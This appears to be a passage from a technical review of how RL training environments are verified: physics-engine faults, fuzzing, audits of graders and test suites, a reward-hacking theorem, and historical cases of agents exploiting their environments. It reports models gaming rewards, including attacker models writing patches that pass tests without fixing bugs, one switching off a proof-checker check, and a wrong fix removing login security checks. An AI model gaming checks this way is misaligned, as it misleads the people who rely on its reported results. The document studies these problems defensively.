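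The investigators first logged the state at every step and flagged any object that sped up at a contact by more than gravity or the robot's push could explain. They then replayed each run with only one setting changed. Limiting the speed at which the engine separates overlapping bodies turned 18 of the 21 flagged failures on the can task into successes. Next they set the can in its basket in 300 positions, with no robot present. The can flew out from 91% of the positions in PhysX, the engine behind RoboTwin, and from 5% in MuJoCo, another engine. That comparison alone would have been weak evidence, because a stiffer contact setting raised the MuJoCo figure to 42%.

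The cause was a constant. When PhysX 5.3.1 computes the distance between two shapes, it treats a triangle with sides $ab$ and $ac$ as having no area if

$$|ab \times ac|^2 \le 2^{-23},$$

with lengths in metres. That works out at an area of about 1.7 square centimetres, and small pieces of a thin basket wall fall below it. The engine then reported a typical overlap of 21.5 millimetres between objects that were really about 15 millimetres apart, and removed the imaginary overlap in one step. Moving 21.5 millimetres in 4 milliseconds takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second. The next version of the engine, 5.4.0, has a threshold of $2^{-46}$, with which all 20 of the false contacts that Zhou and colleagues traced disappeared.

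With the smaller threshold, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts at five container tasks, compared with 89 before. The change made no difference on 39 other tasks. The fault could also cause successes, because a can thrown into the air sometimes landed back in the basket. Of 19 successful runs that contained a false contact, 10 became failures on replay, though a replay repeats the recorded actions, which may not suit the changed simulation. These results concern scoring rather than training, but a policy trained in the same engine would have been penalized for correct placements.

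Watching a simulation is a poor substitute for logging it. Zhou and colleagues point out that the false contact ends within a single physics step, too quickly for any video frame to catch. A viewer sees the can leave the basket but cannot tell why. For *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 500 video clips of physics failures in games and 500 clips without any. The best automated method told the two apart with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, so today's figure is probably higher. Even a more accurate method would not recover what happened between frames.

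### Automatic search for faults

Fuzzing means automatically generating inputs to find ones that break a program. A fuzzer needs a source of inputs and an oracle, which is a rule for recognising a wrong result. Checking for crashes is an easy oracle, but physics engines rarely crash. When they fail, they usually return a wrong answer and keep running.

Xiao and colleagues built their fuzzer, PhyFu, with an oracle based on a mathematical property. Two different starting states cannot lead to the same final state if the physical process is deterministic, non-chaotic and frictionless, and the outside forces are fixed. PhyFu runs the engine from a valid starting state, records the final state, then nudges the starting state and runs the engine again. Modern engines also compute gradients, which describe how the final state would shift if the starting state shifted, and PhyFu uses them to bring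 the second final state towards the first. If the final states match while the starting states still differ, the engine has computed motion wrongly, and if they never match, the gradients are wrong. PhyFu first tries the starting states furthest from those already found harmless, which raised the number of errors found by 13% to 195%, depending on the scene.

The researchers tested Brax, Nimble, NVIDIA's Warp and Taichi on two scenes each, with 10,000 inputs per scene. Of the 80,000 inputs, 5,932 (7.4%) gave wrong results, though many of these may share the same fault. The researchers set aside a few hundred of the inputs as possible false alarms. By publication, they had traced seven underlying faults with the developers' help, and the developers had fixed two. The ban on friction is a serious restriction for the warehouse, where a robot moves only because its wheels grip the floor.

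The faults lay at every level of the software. Brax checked for contact only at the end of each time step, so it missed collisions that happened within a step. At 50 steps a second, a ball moving at 10 metres per second travels 20 centimetres per step and can pass through a 5-centimetre wall. A Brax user had independently complained of poor training results from the same fault, which the developers called "definitely one of the big problems plaguing most simulators". In Taichi, the simulation code was correct, but the compiler, the program that translates it into machine instructions, translated the gradient computation wrongly, so reading the simulator's source alone would not have revealed the fault. This weakens the case for trusting an environment because people can read its code, since they would also have to trust the compiler, the graphics hardware and every library in between.

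### Collisions that CARLA did not register

A training environment for automated driving normally penalises collisions, using a sensor in the simulator to detect them. *ICSFuzz* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) looked for collisions that the sensor in the CARLA simulator failed to report. Earlier fuzzers had searched for mistakes by the driving software and relied on the sensor to determine whether the car had crashed.

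Fu and colleagues reasoned that a missed collision is still a collision, so it probably happens under conditions similar to those of one that the sensor reports. From 58 papers and two official reports on real accidents, they chose six common situations, including running into the car ahead, colliding at a junction and hitting a pedestrian who crosses the road. In each situation, ICSFuzz starts with a collision that the sensor reports, then reruns the scene with small changes to the distance, speed and angle. After each run, it records a missed collision if the three-dimensional box around the car overlaps the box around the other party but the sensor reports nothing. When too many runs produce no collision at all, it moves on.

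For comparison, they added the same overlap check to DriveFuzz, an established fuzzer for driving software that starts from safe scenes and varies them at random. Each program ran for 36 hours on CARLA 0.9.13, which was described at the time as the latest stable version.

| Search method | Missed collisions | Types |
|---|---|---|
| DriveFuzz | 12 | 3 |
| ICSFuzz with random changes | 65 | 9 |
| ICSFuzz starting from safe scenes | 148 | 10 |
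| ICSFuzz | 473 | 10 |

For the three types that both programs found, the share of test scenes that contained a missed collision was 10 to 20 times higher with ICSFuzz, which also found one about 20 to 70 times faster on average. Two variants of ICSFuzz, each lacking one of the method's two ideas, found far fewer cases, so both ideas contributed to the gain.

Boxes can overlap without the objects inside them touching, particularly around a bicycle, so the overlap check could raise false alarms. However, CARLA's developers confirmed all the missed collisions and soon fixed some of them. As with PhyFu, 473 is the number of scenes, not faults. In some scenes the car only grazed something, but in others it knocked a pedestrian down or sent a bicycle flying. Once the search was in the right region, CARLA failed to report about 41% of ICSFuzz's test scenes for one type of bicycle collision. A policy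 trained on such scenes would often have received no penalty for hitting a cyclist.

The public record does not show a complete repair of the fault in CARLA's collision sensor. OSV's catalogue entry, *CVE-2024-33903* (2024), covers all versions up to 0.9.15.2 and describes the sensor as mishandling some situations involving pedestrians or bicycles. It links to a proposed code change as the fix but names no repaired version. Positive Technologies' *PT-2024-25538 · Carla · Carla* (2024) credits the discovery to a user called Aoooooa. That name also appears in the address of ICSFuzz's project page, so this is very probably the fault that Fu and colleagues reported. MattRoweEAIF's *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (2025), which announced the next version in the series, describes new rendering tools and left-hand traffic but no change to the collision sensor, and CARLA's changelog lists none either. Version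 0.10.0 replaced the physics engine, so the old faults and repairs may not carry over. It would be sensible to test the sensor on a few hundred simulated collisions between cars and cyclists before training a policy in CARLA.

### What a proof would add

All the methods so far test only some of the possible inputs, and Xiao and colleagues concede that their testing cannot guarantee that an engine is correct. A formal proof covers every input, and for a small simulator a computer can try them all. Two robots on a floor of 10 by 10 squares have 9,900 possible pairs of positions and 16 pairs of headings. If each robot has four commands, there are about 2.5 million combinations of state and command, and a program can check in moments that none of them lets the robots share or swap squares. With ten robots there are more than $10^{25}$ states, too many to check individually, so an engineer needs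 a general argument about the update rule, which a proof checker can then confirm.

Simulators of continuous physics are harder to prove correct. In 2023 Xiao and colleagues considered proof extremely challenging for software as complex as a physics engine, which can run to hundreds of thousands of lines. Proofs take much less work now because of AI, as the work on verified programs shows. Some simulators also offer partial guarantees. Zhou and colleagues point to Rigid IPC, a simulation method that guarantees that no step ends with two bodies overlapping, and note that PhysX and MuJoCo offer nothing comparable. Trying to prove that PhysX's distance routine agrees with ordinary geometry would have exposed the faulty threshold, because the proof would have failed there. But a proof can only verify that a simulator meets its specification. It would confirm that the simulated robot brakes at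 2 metres per second squared, as specified, even though the loaded robot in the warehouse needs twice the distance to stop.

### One state in a million

Suppose an otherwise sound simulator contains a fault that appears in one state in a million. The engineers draw 100,000 states at random and test each. The chance that they miss the fault is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90.$$

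They would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of finding it. Running that many is easy in a simulated grid but very hard in a detailed driving simulator. The CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* averaged about 13 minutes each, so 3 million would take one machine 74 years.

A policy visits far more states during training than testers do. Even before it has learned anything about the fault, if it meets the faulty state as often as testers would, about once in a million steps, it will reach that state about 1,000 times in a billion training steps. Successive states resemble each other, so these visits may cluster into fewer separate occasions, but the chance of no visit at all is usually negligible.

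If a simulator fault increases the agent's reward, training makes the actions that led to it more likely. If each update raised the frequency of the faulty state by 10%, it would go from one state in a million to one in two after about 138 updates. Agents have found and exploited physics faults in this way.

Random testing can miss a rare fault that a trained policy exploits often. Let $\Delta(s, a)$ be the reward that the policy receives for action $a$ in state $s$ beyond what a faultless environment would give. Random testing estimates $\mathbb{E}_D[\Delta]$, where $D$ is the distribution from which the testers draw. If the fault yields 100 points in one state in a million and nothing elsewhere, this average is 0.0001 points, too small to notice beside a reward of 1 per parcel. After training, the relevant average is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta]$, taken over the states that the policy visits.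 A policy that triggers the fault at every tenth step collects an extra 10 points per step, 100,000 times the testers' estimate. The two averages differ this much because training shifts the policy towards states that yield more reward, while the testers' distribution stays fixed. A low average error in random tests is therefore weak evidence about the errors an optimiser will encounter, and the same arithmetic applies to errors in reward code.

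Training does not find every fault. If triggering one takes an exact sequence of 20 commands, and the robot picks among four commands at random, the sequence comes up about once in $10^{12}$ attempts. A billion training steps would be very unlikely to produce it unless part of the sequence already earns reward. Policies also learn to avoid faults that reduce their reward, as the flying can would. These faults do a different kind of harm, because the policy may learn to avoid thin-walled baskets for no good reason.

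Testers can use optimisation to find faults too. ICSFuzz found seven times as many missed collisions as a variant of itself that made random changes. A company could also train a second policy in the warehouse simulator and reward it only for breaking a conservation law or passing through a wall. Any such violation would be a confirmed fault in the simulator. If the second policy found none, the parcel robot might still find one by training for longer or with a better algorithm.

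Another option is to check the states that the policy reaches. Zhou and colleagues' monitor adds roughly 10 milliseconds of computing to each physics step. At that rate, checking a billion steps would take about 116 days on one machine, or a day on 116 machines. This kind of check removes the mismatch between the states that testers try and those that the policy reaches. But unlike a proof or an exhaustive check, it has to be repeated whenever the company retrains its robot, because the new policy may reach other states.

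## How reward code is audited and how often it is wrong

The reward premise is that the reward is high only when the policy does the task as intended. Auditors test it by producing work that deserves no reward and running the reward code on it, much as fuzzers test a simulator.

Reward code may not match its specification. For example, a mathematics grader that should check a model's final answer may check the first number in the response instead, so a response that starts with the correct answer, 12, but concludes with 15 gets full marks. The specification may also not match the intention, as with the rule that gives the parcel robot a point for every crossing of the packing station's edge. Either fault can also make reward code reject correct work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey, includes an example of a coding error, in which an agent exploits a buffer overflow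 (a memory error) in its reward function, and one of a bad specification, in which a cleaning robot closes its eyes so that it sees no mess. When the reward code is a test suite, code and specification are hard to separate, because the tests are usually the only exact statement of what a patch must do.

### Fuzzing answer checkers

A grader for short answers is the easiest kind to attack, because the attacker knows which answers are right. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote careless and strict versions of graders for arithmetic answers, tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to another program) and short Python functions. Ray then fuzzed them with a generator that produced flawed responses by category, such as two contradictory answers, a wrong tool name, or a program that prints the expected result instead of returning it.

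The careless graders accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict graders accepted none. Ray also added the arithmetic checks one at a time. Requiring a marked final answer cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 83% to 23%, a check for contradictory answers didn't change it, and a tighter numerical tolerance reduced it to zero.

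Ray put the faults into the careless graders on purpose, so these percentages don't show how common such faults are. The tests of existing software are better evidence. The open-source grader math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the right value appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer. Whether that is an error depends on the specification, and Ray's was stricter than math-verify's. A grader built on the algebra package SymPy accepted none of the 60 wrong answers and all 40 correct ones, though it failed to parse 24 of the 100 responses, compared with 10 for math-verify. A third program, jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong tool calls only because it could not parse any of them, but an audit that reported only the error rate would have given it a perfect score.

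A search through a fixed pool of response templates, using only the reward as feedback, found an exploit in the careless arithmetic grader within two queries in 94 of 100 trials and within four in all 100. Another search, which kept and varied the highest-scoring templates, reached an average reward of 0.97 from that grader while only 15% of its answers were correct.

### Attacking test suites

Many different patches can fix the same bug, so an auditor has no list of correct patches to check against. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) instead compares each patch's behavior with that of the reference fix, the patch that the project's developers adopted.

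The main audit covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source Python projects that engineers screened for OpenAI. A language model acting as the attacker receives the bug report, the tests that fail before the fix and must pass after it, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, which it is told to avoid. It then proposes up to three patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug, and Rajan runs the ones the model is confident about, using the task's container.

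A patch that passes may be correct even if the attacker meant it to be wrong, so Rajan first compares its text with the reference fix. If they differ, another model writes a probe, a short script that calls the changed code with 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan runs the probe twice on the reference fix, drops any input whose result varies, and then runs it on the attacker's patch. The task counts as hackable if at least one passing patch gives a different result from the reference fix on any remaining input.

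With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, patches passed on 14 of the 49 tasks. On three of these, every passing patch was the reference fix or a trivial rewording of it, so the check lowered the rate from 28.6% to 22.4%. Some of the remaining patches were blatant. In one, a function that should have returned the contents of a block of memory always returned the word "memoryview", which the test expected. Another patch looked up which functions had called it and behaved correctly only when it found the names of two tests.

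Rajan then repeated the attack with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with and without the excerpt from the reference fix.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Hackable tasks | Hackable on a case in the fault report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 14 of 49 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 (three runs) | 31 to 33 of 49 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, reference fix hidden (three runs) | 22 to 28 of 49 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

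A patch that behaves differently from the reference fix may still be a valid repair, so the last column counts only differences on cases the fault report describes. Rajan also read Sonnet 4's passing patches and found clear hacks on 8 of the 49 tasks, or 16.3%. Nobody read the stronger model's patches this way, so the 57.8% probably includes some legitimate alternatives. When Rajan hid the reference fix, 28 of the 91 passing patches were that fix anyway, either because the shortest patch that passes is often the real repair or because the model remembered it from training.

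### Why the rate depends on the attacker

The tests were identical in all these runs, yet the rate more than doubled with a better attacker. An audit measures whether a particular attacker finds a wrong program that passes the tests in a given number of attempts. If "hackable" meant only that such a program exists, the rate would be close to 100% for every benchmark, because almost any finite test suite accepts some wrong program, such as one that stores the expected outputs.

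An attacker that succeeds on a task with probability $p$ in one run succeeds at least once in $k$ independent runs with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ were 0.578 for every task, three runs per task would break about 92% of them. Sonnet 5.5 broke 35 of the 49, or 71%, because it succeeds on some tasks nearly every time and on others almost never. More attempts still raise the share of tasks broken, and a policy makes very many attempts during training.

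This weakens one argument for checking the environment, that the check remains valid when the policy changes. A proof about the reward code would remain valid, but an audit by attack gives only a lower bound on what a stronger attacker could find, and a superhuman policy may be stronger than any attacker the auditors have.

The rate can also overstate the danger, because a policy in training usually sees neither the tests nor the reference fix, and nobody asks it to cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models text games with the same detectable loopholes planted in them. On average, the models exploited the loopholes at rates from 8.5% to 28.5%, and the rates didn't simply follow skill at the games. In a smaller experiment, most of the five models tested exploited the loopholes more often as the games got harder.

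Rajan looked for signs that coding systems benefit from weak tests in the published results of 134 systems. These systems passed the hackable tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same rated difficulty. The gap was almost as large (27.1 points) for the tasks that the attacker passed at all, because some tasks are easier to pass, honestly or not. After Rajan allowed for this and pooled the three attacker runs, a modest effect remained ($p = 0.014$).

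### Wrong fixes in training data

Patches that tests have already rewarded are a better guide to what the tests do in training. SWE-smith, a collection of software tasks with artificially inserted faults, includes 5,016 recorded attempts that its creators kept because the patches passed the tests, and used to train a coding model. Rajan took one attempt per task from 12 projects, leaving out patches identical to the reference fix. The probes gave a clear result for 873 of these attempts.

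Of these patches, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference fix on some input, and 19.4% did so on a case the fault report described. A model reviewed that 19.4% and judged 60 patches, or 6.9% of the 873, to be wrong fixes. Most of the others differed in harmless ways, such as the order of results. In 15 of these harmless cases, the patch followed the fault report more closely than the reference fix did, so the reference fixes are not fully reliable either.

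One wrong fix detected the random seeds used by the tests and returned answers from a stored table. Another removed the security checks from a login service. A second model, without access to the first one's results, flagged 56 of the same 60 cases and 32 others, which puts the rate between 6.4% and 10.5%. No person labelled any of these cases. The same method gave 5.4% for another public training set, R2E-Gym, and 2.3% for a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, where the review was stricter.

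Rajan also attacked four benchmarks released in 2026. One was SWE-bench Pro V2, whose maintainers had just spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Sonnet 5.5 still broke 23 of the 100 tasks Rajan sampled. It also broke 9 of 112 tasks on DeepSWE and two on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of command-line tasks. In one of those two, it got a proof accepted by switching off a central check in the proof checker Lean. A proof checker is therefore a stronger grader than a test suite only if the model cannot change its settings.

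A model that is simply trying to pass cheats much less than an attacker could. On DeepSWE, Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models and confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong. This count is cautious because each confirmation required a difference on a stated requirement and agreement among three model reviews. TestJack, another auditing system, refuted 43.5% of the passing attempts it examined on DeepSWE, but with different models and a different definition of wrong.

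### Graders for scientific work

Graders that score scientific results were much harder to fool. Terminal-Bench-Science tasks require outputs such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps. Rajan gave an AI agent up to an hour per task to get past the grader without solving the problem. The agent completed attempts on 61 tasks and passed none. Rajan's earlier single-attempt attacks had succeeded on one of 67 tasks.

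Grader mutation starts from the correct output, damages it in a known way, such as scaling it, adding noise or shuffling its rows, and checks whether the grader rejects it. Rajan ran 780 damaged outputs through 40 graders, and 35 of the graders accepted nothing that was clearly wrong. Of the other five, four accepted outputs that were further off than the task's stated precision allowed. The fifth checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, and gave full marks when every location in the table had been replaced by "not a number". The attacks had missed all five faulty graders. An attacker looks for a shortcut to a passing answer, and so can miss the loose tolerances and unread values that mutation finds. Repairing these faults can require a decision about the specification. One grader accepted a map with every value 34% too high, and only an expert in the field can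 say how much error the method should be allowed.

### Repairs that reject the reference fix

An auditor who finds a patch that wrongly passes can add a test that the patch fails, but the new test may also reject correct work. Rajan had a language model write such tests and ran them on the reference fixes. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference fix. The causes included a wrong import path and a test that demanded the opposite of the documented behaviour.

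Running every new test on the reference fix catches these mistakes immediately, but the test must also fail on the bad patch. Rajan compared actual runs with the verdicts of a model acting as judge. Of the judge's 61 verdicts that a test blocked the bad patch it targeted, only 31 were right. In 14 cases the test failed on the reference fix, and in the other 16 it passed on both patches, so it blocked nothing. In one set of repairs, the judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks were fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan's own scripts also had faults that raised no error. One script applied only the parts of a patch that fit and ran the tests anyway.

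A later version of the process keeps a new test only if the reference fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it. This version has produced tests for 290 of the 324 wrong patches that Rajan has now confirmed in the SWE-smith data. Each test blocks one known wrong patch, but may not block others that a policy might find.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 practitioners who build, buy or sell training environments. The interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". Some loopholes lie outside the tests. For example, a model may search for a published solution or look up a later version of the project that already contains the fix. One researcher complained that many environments are buggy, hastily generated copies of websites. The interviewees gave no error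 rates, so their answers show where the effort goes but not how often it fails.

The interviewees put the price of a typical task at $200 to $2,000. Rajan's probes of the SWE-smith attempts cost about 5 cents each, so probing is cheap once a reference fix exists. The interviewees' main bottleneck was maintaining quality as the number of tasks grows, particularly managing the people who write them. Several wanted a model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts before they would use a task. This filter removes impossible tasks, but it keeps any task that a model can pass only by cheating.

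### Correct work rejected

SWE-bench Verified's tests also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description never mentioned. One task asked for a program to use Python's type hints in its diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed.

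The 138 tasks were the hardest ones for a strong model, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks among them mean that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. A test suite can be both too strict and too lax, for example if it requires a specific function name but tests that function on only two inputs.

Rejecting correct work leaves the reward premise true, because a high reward can still mean that the policy did the task, but it undermines the training premise. Suppose all ten attempts at the type-hint task are correct but only one happens to call its function `get_annotation`. The advantage formula given earlier gives that attempt $(1-0.1)/0.3 = 3$ and each of the other nine about $-0.33$. Training then strongly reinforces a lucky guess at the name and discourages nine good solutions.

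Flawed reward code may also favour memory over skill. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these tasks required a specific parameter name, and in its written reasoning the model recalled that name from a project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers named tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Rajan's attacks broke 23% of the sampled tasks even after the benchmark's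 maintainers had repaired it. The tasks and criteria differ, but the comparison suggests that reviewers who read tests overlook many of the gaps that an attacker finds.

### A theorem about imperfect rewards

Could careful engineers write a reward that is simpler than what they really want but still safe to maximise? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that in general they cannot. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy under the intended reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the reward that the engineers coded. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

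$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, the coded reward ranks the two policies the wrong way round.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the code rewards only the attic. Policy A cleans the attic, and policy B cleans the bedroom and the kitchen. A scores 1 under both the coded and the intended reward, while B scores 0 under the coded reward and 2 under the intended one. Training that moved the robot from B to A would raise the coded reward and halve the value of the work.

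Now suppose the code rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen. If each policy either always or never cleans a given room, there are eight policies. The coded reward never ranks two of them in the opposite order from the intended reward, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms. This no longer holds once policies can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, on half of all days, scores 0.5 under both rewards. A policy that cleans only the kitchen, every day, scores 0 under the coded reward and 1 under the intended one, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

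The theorem generalises this. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which means that it includes some policy together with every sufficiently small change to that policy's action probabilities. On such a set, two rewards that never reverse a pair must rank all policies identically, unless one of the rewards is constant and ranks nothing. The proof relies on the fact that expected return is linear in visit counts:

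$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a),$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Going from the kitchen policy to the attic policy changes the frequency of cleaning the three rooms by $(0.5, 0, -1)$. This adds 0.5 to the coded return and takes 0.5 from the intended one. Whenever two non-constant rewards rank policies differently, some such change in the visit counts raises one return and lowers the other, and an open set always has room for a small step in that direction.

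The theorem still applies when only good policies are considered. Skalse and colleagues show that the policies within some small distance of the best return still contain an open set, and so do those that are almost deterministic. The theorem doesn't apply when the set of policies is finite, as with the eight cleaning policies or all deterministic policies in a finite environment. For any intended reward there is then a different, non-constant reward that never reverses the order of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, they always do. If B scores higher than A under the intended reward, a coded reward can only keep that order, reverse it or make them tie, so no useful simplification exists. Some infinite sets without an open subset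 also allow a different, non-constant reward that never reverses the order, but others don't.

Real policies fall between these cases. A neural network usually assigns probabilities to actions, so it is not deterministic. But a network with fewer parameters than the environment has states cannot make every small change to those probabilities independently, so the policies it can represent contain no open set, and the theorem doesn't settle whether the reward is hackable. In software repair, the theorem isn't needed to show that nearly every test suite is hackable by this definition. If the tests accept one wrong patch, a policy that always submits it has an average reward of 1 and a true value of 0, while a policy that submits a correct patch half the time and a failing one otherwise scores 0.5 on both.

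The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues say themselves: "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". It also counts reversals that training would never encounter. Their example is an agent that learns to wash dishes and could, in principle, have solved climate change for no reward. They suggest ignoring small reversals, and a simple bound shows when that would be enough. If the coded reward is within $\eta$ of the intended reward at every step, a policy that it wrongly prefers can be worse by at most

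$$\frac{2\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound on the loss is 2 points. A warehouse company might tolerate that loss, but the bound is useless for a test suite, where accepting one wrong patch is an error of a full point.

### Evidence that weak tests do little harm

Rajan measures test suites and makes no claim about how they affect a trained model. An early version of the audit called for an experiment to test this directly, and Zhang (2026) ran one in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, using MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 exercises with either MBPP's own tests, about three per exercise, or about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Zhang kept everything else the same and ran each version with five random seeds.

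Zhang used the larger test suites to score both models on 292 new exercises. The model trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher than the one trained on the weak tests. The 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance. During training, however, the weak tests had inflated the average reward by 8.37 points. About half of the programs that passed the weak tests but failed the larger suites were actually wrong, and most of the others failed because of defects in the larger suites.

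The formula for advantages helps explain the small effect. A wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so when both occur among the attempts at an exercise, training does not favour the wrong one. Training reinforces only wrong programs when every passing attempt is wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups of attempts with at least one pass. Zhang also found that the untrained model already made the same mistakes and that the share of rewarded programs with these mistakes did not grow. The share also did not grow in runs twice as long with two other small models, although for one of them the test could easily have missed a moderate rise.

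Auditors can also use Zhang's method to forecast false rewards with little compute. Before training, Zhang drew 16 solutions per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones. These counts closely predicted which exercises would later reward wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80). Repairing the tests for just 18 exercises would have removed about half of the false rewards.

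The experiment is good evidence that a weak test suite does not always ruin a policy. However, it covers only small models, short exercises and 400 training steps, and the models could have solved most of the exercises honestly. Training should push a model towards wrong work most strongly when the model cannot do the task but can pass the tests, and developers most want to train on tasks at the edge of a policy's ability. The damage also depends on the kind of error. Zhang cites Plesner and colleagues, who found that random grading errors of up to 15% did little damage, and Egashira and colleagues, who built systematic errors into arithmetic graders and saw results that ranged from slower learning to collapse. Larger agents have also found and exploited faults during training.

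Even in Zhang's experiment, the training reward overstated the model's ability by about 8 points. A company that had checked its simulator thoroughly would still have made this error if it had used the reward to measure the policy.

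## Agents that exploited faults in their environments

Zhang's small models gained little from the weak tests they trained on, but researchers have recorded agents exploiting their environments since the 1990s. These agents exploited three kinds of fault: errors in the simulator, errors in the reward code, and badly chosen rewards that the code computed as specified. Verification can catch errors in the simulator and the reward code, but only validation can catch a badly chosen reward.

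### Cases from 1994 to 2018

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that swam and walked, and warned that such a search would inevitably find and exploit any error in the physics that leaked energy, even a rounding error. A few years later Robert Feldt ran into an error of this kind when he used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best-scoring programs, to write software that brakes a landing aircraft. A program scored well if it put little force on the plane. Some of the evolved programs applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number overflowed and the simulator recorded almost no force. These programs received perfect scores for landings that would have wrecked the aircraft. A unit test that applied an extreme force would have exposed this fault in the simulator.

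OpenAI's best-known case, from 2016, involved a badly chosen reward. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI used those points as the reward and expected the agent to finish the race. Instead, the agent circled a lagoon, hitting three targets that kept reappearing. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20% more than human players on average, which made it superhuman by that measure. The game and its scoring worked as written, so verification would have found no fault in them.

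A simulator can also mislead a search without containing any coding error. In model-based control, engineers fit a model of a machine to measurements and search for a controller that does well in the model. The search favours controllers whose performance the model overestimates. Suppose 100 controllers are equally good in reality, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. The controller that looks best will seem about 2.5 points better than it is. With 10,000 controllers, the gap is about 3.9 points. Kurutach and colleagues found in 2018 that training pushed policies towards situations for which the model had too little training data. They fitted several models and kept optimising only while the policy improved in most of them.

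In the same year, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that had learned to imitate a Doom-like game in which the player dodges fireballs. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from firing. With the imitation's randomness set low, the agent survived an average of 2,086 steps there but only 193 in the real game, fewer than the 210 steps that a randomly moving agent survived. When Ha and Schmidhuber raised the randomness, which made the flaws harder to exploit, the agent survived 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game. Running the agent in the real game exposed the simulator's flaw, which nobody could have found by reading the code because the monsters' behaviour was stored in learned weights.

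### Sudden shifts as policies grow more capable

In the lagoon case, anyone watching the agent could see the problem at once. A reward that works well for every policy the testers try but fails for a stronger one would be harder to deal with. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) looked for such failures in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated problems (road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid). They then trained policies of different sizes on each flawed reward and measured the results with the intended one.

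In one of the traffic problems, cars join a highway from a side road, and the policy controls some of the cars. The intended reward is for a short average journey time, and the flawed reward is for a high average speed, which sounds equivalent. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones learned to stop their car on the ramp and never merge. Suppose 20 cars on the highway travel at 20 metres per second and one car waits to join. If merging slows everybody to 18, the average speed is 18. If the car stays put, the average is $(20 \times 20 + 0)/21 \approx 19$. The flawed reward is therefore higher when the car stays on the ramp, even though its passengers never reach their destination.

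Larger networks scored worse on the intended reward in five of the nine cases. In four of these, the drop was abrupt. At some size the policy switched to a different strategy, which raised the flawed reward and sharply lowered the intended one. Pan and colleagues call these shifts phase transitions. In most of the nine cases the two rewards were strongly correlated, so a designer who compared them on ordinary policies would have been reassured.

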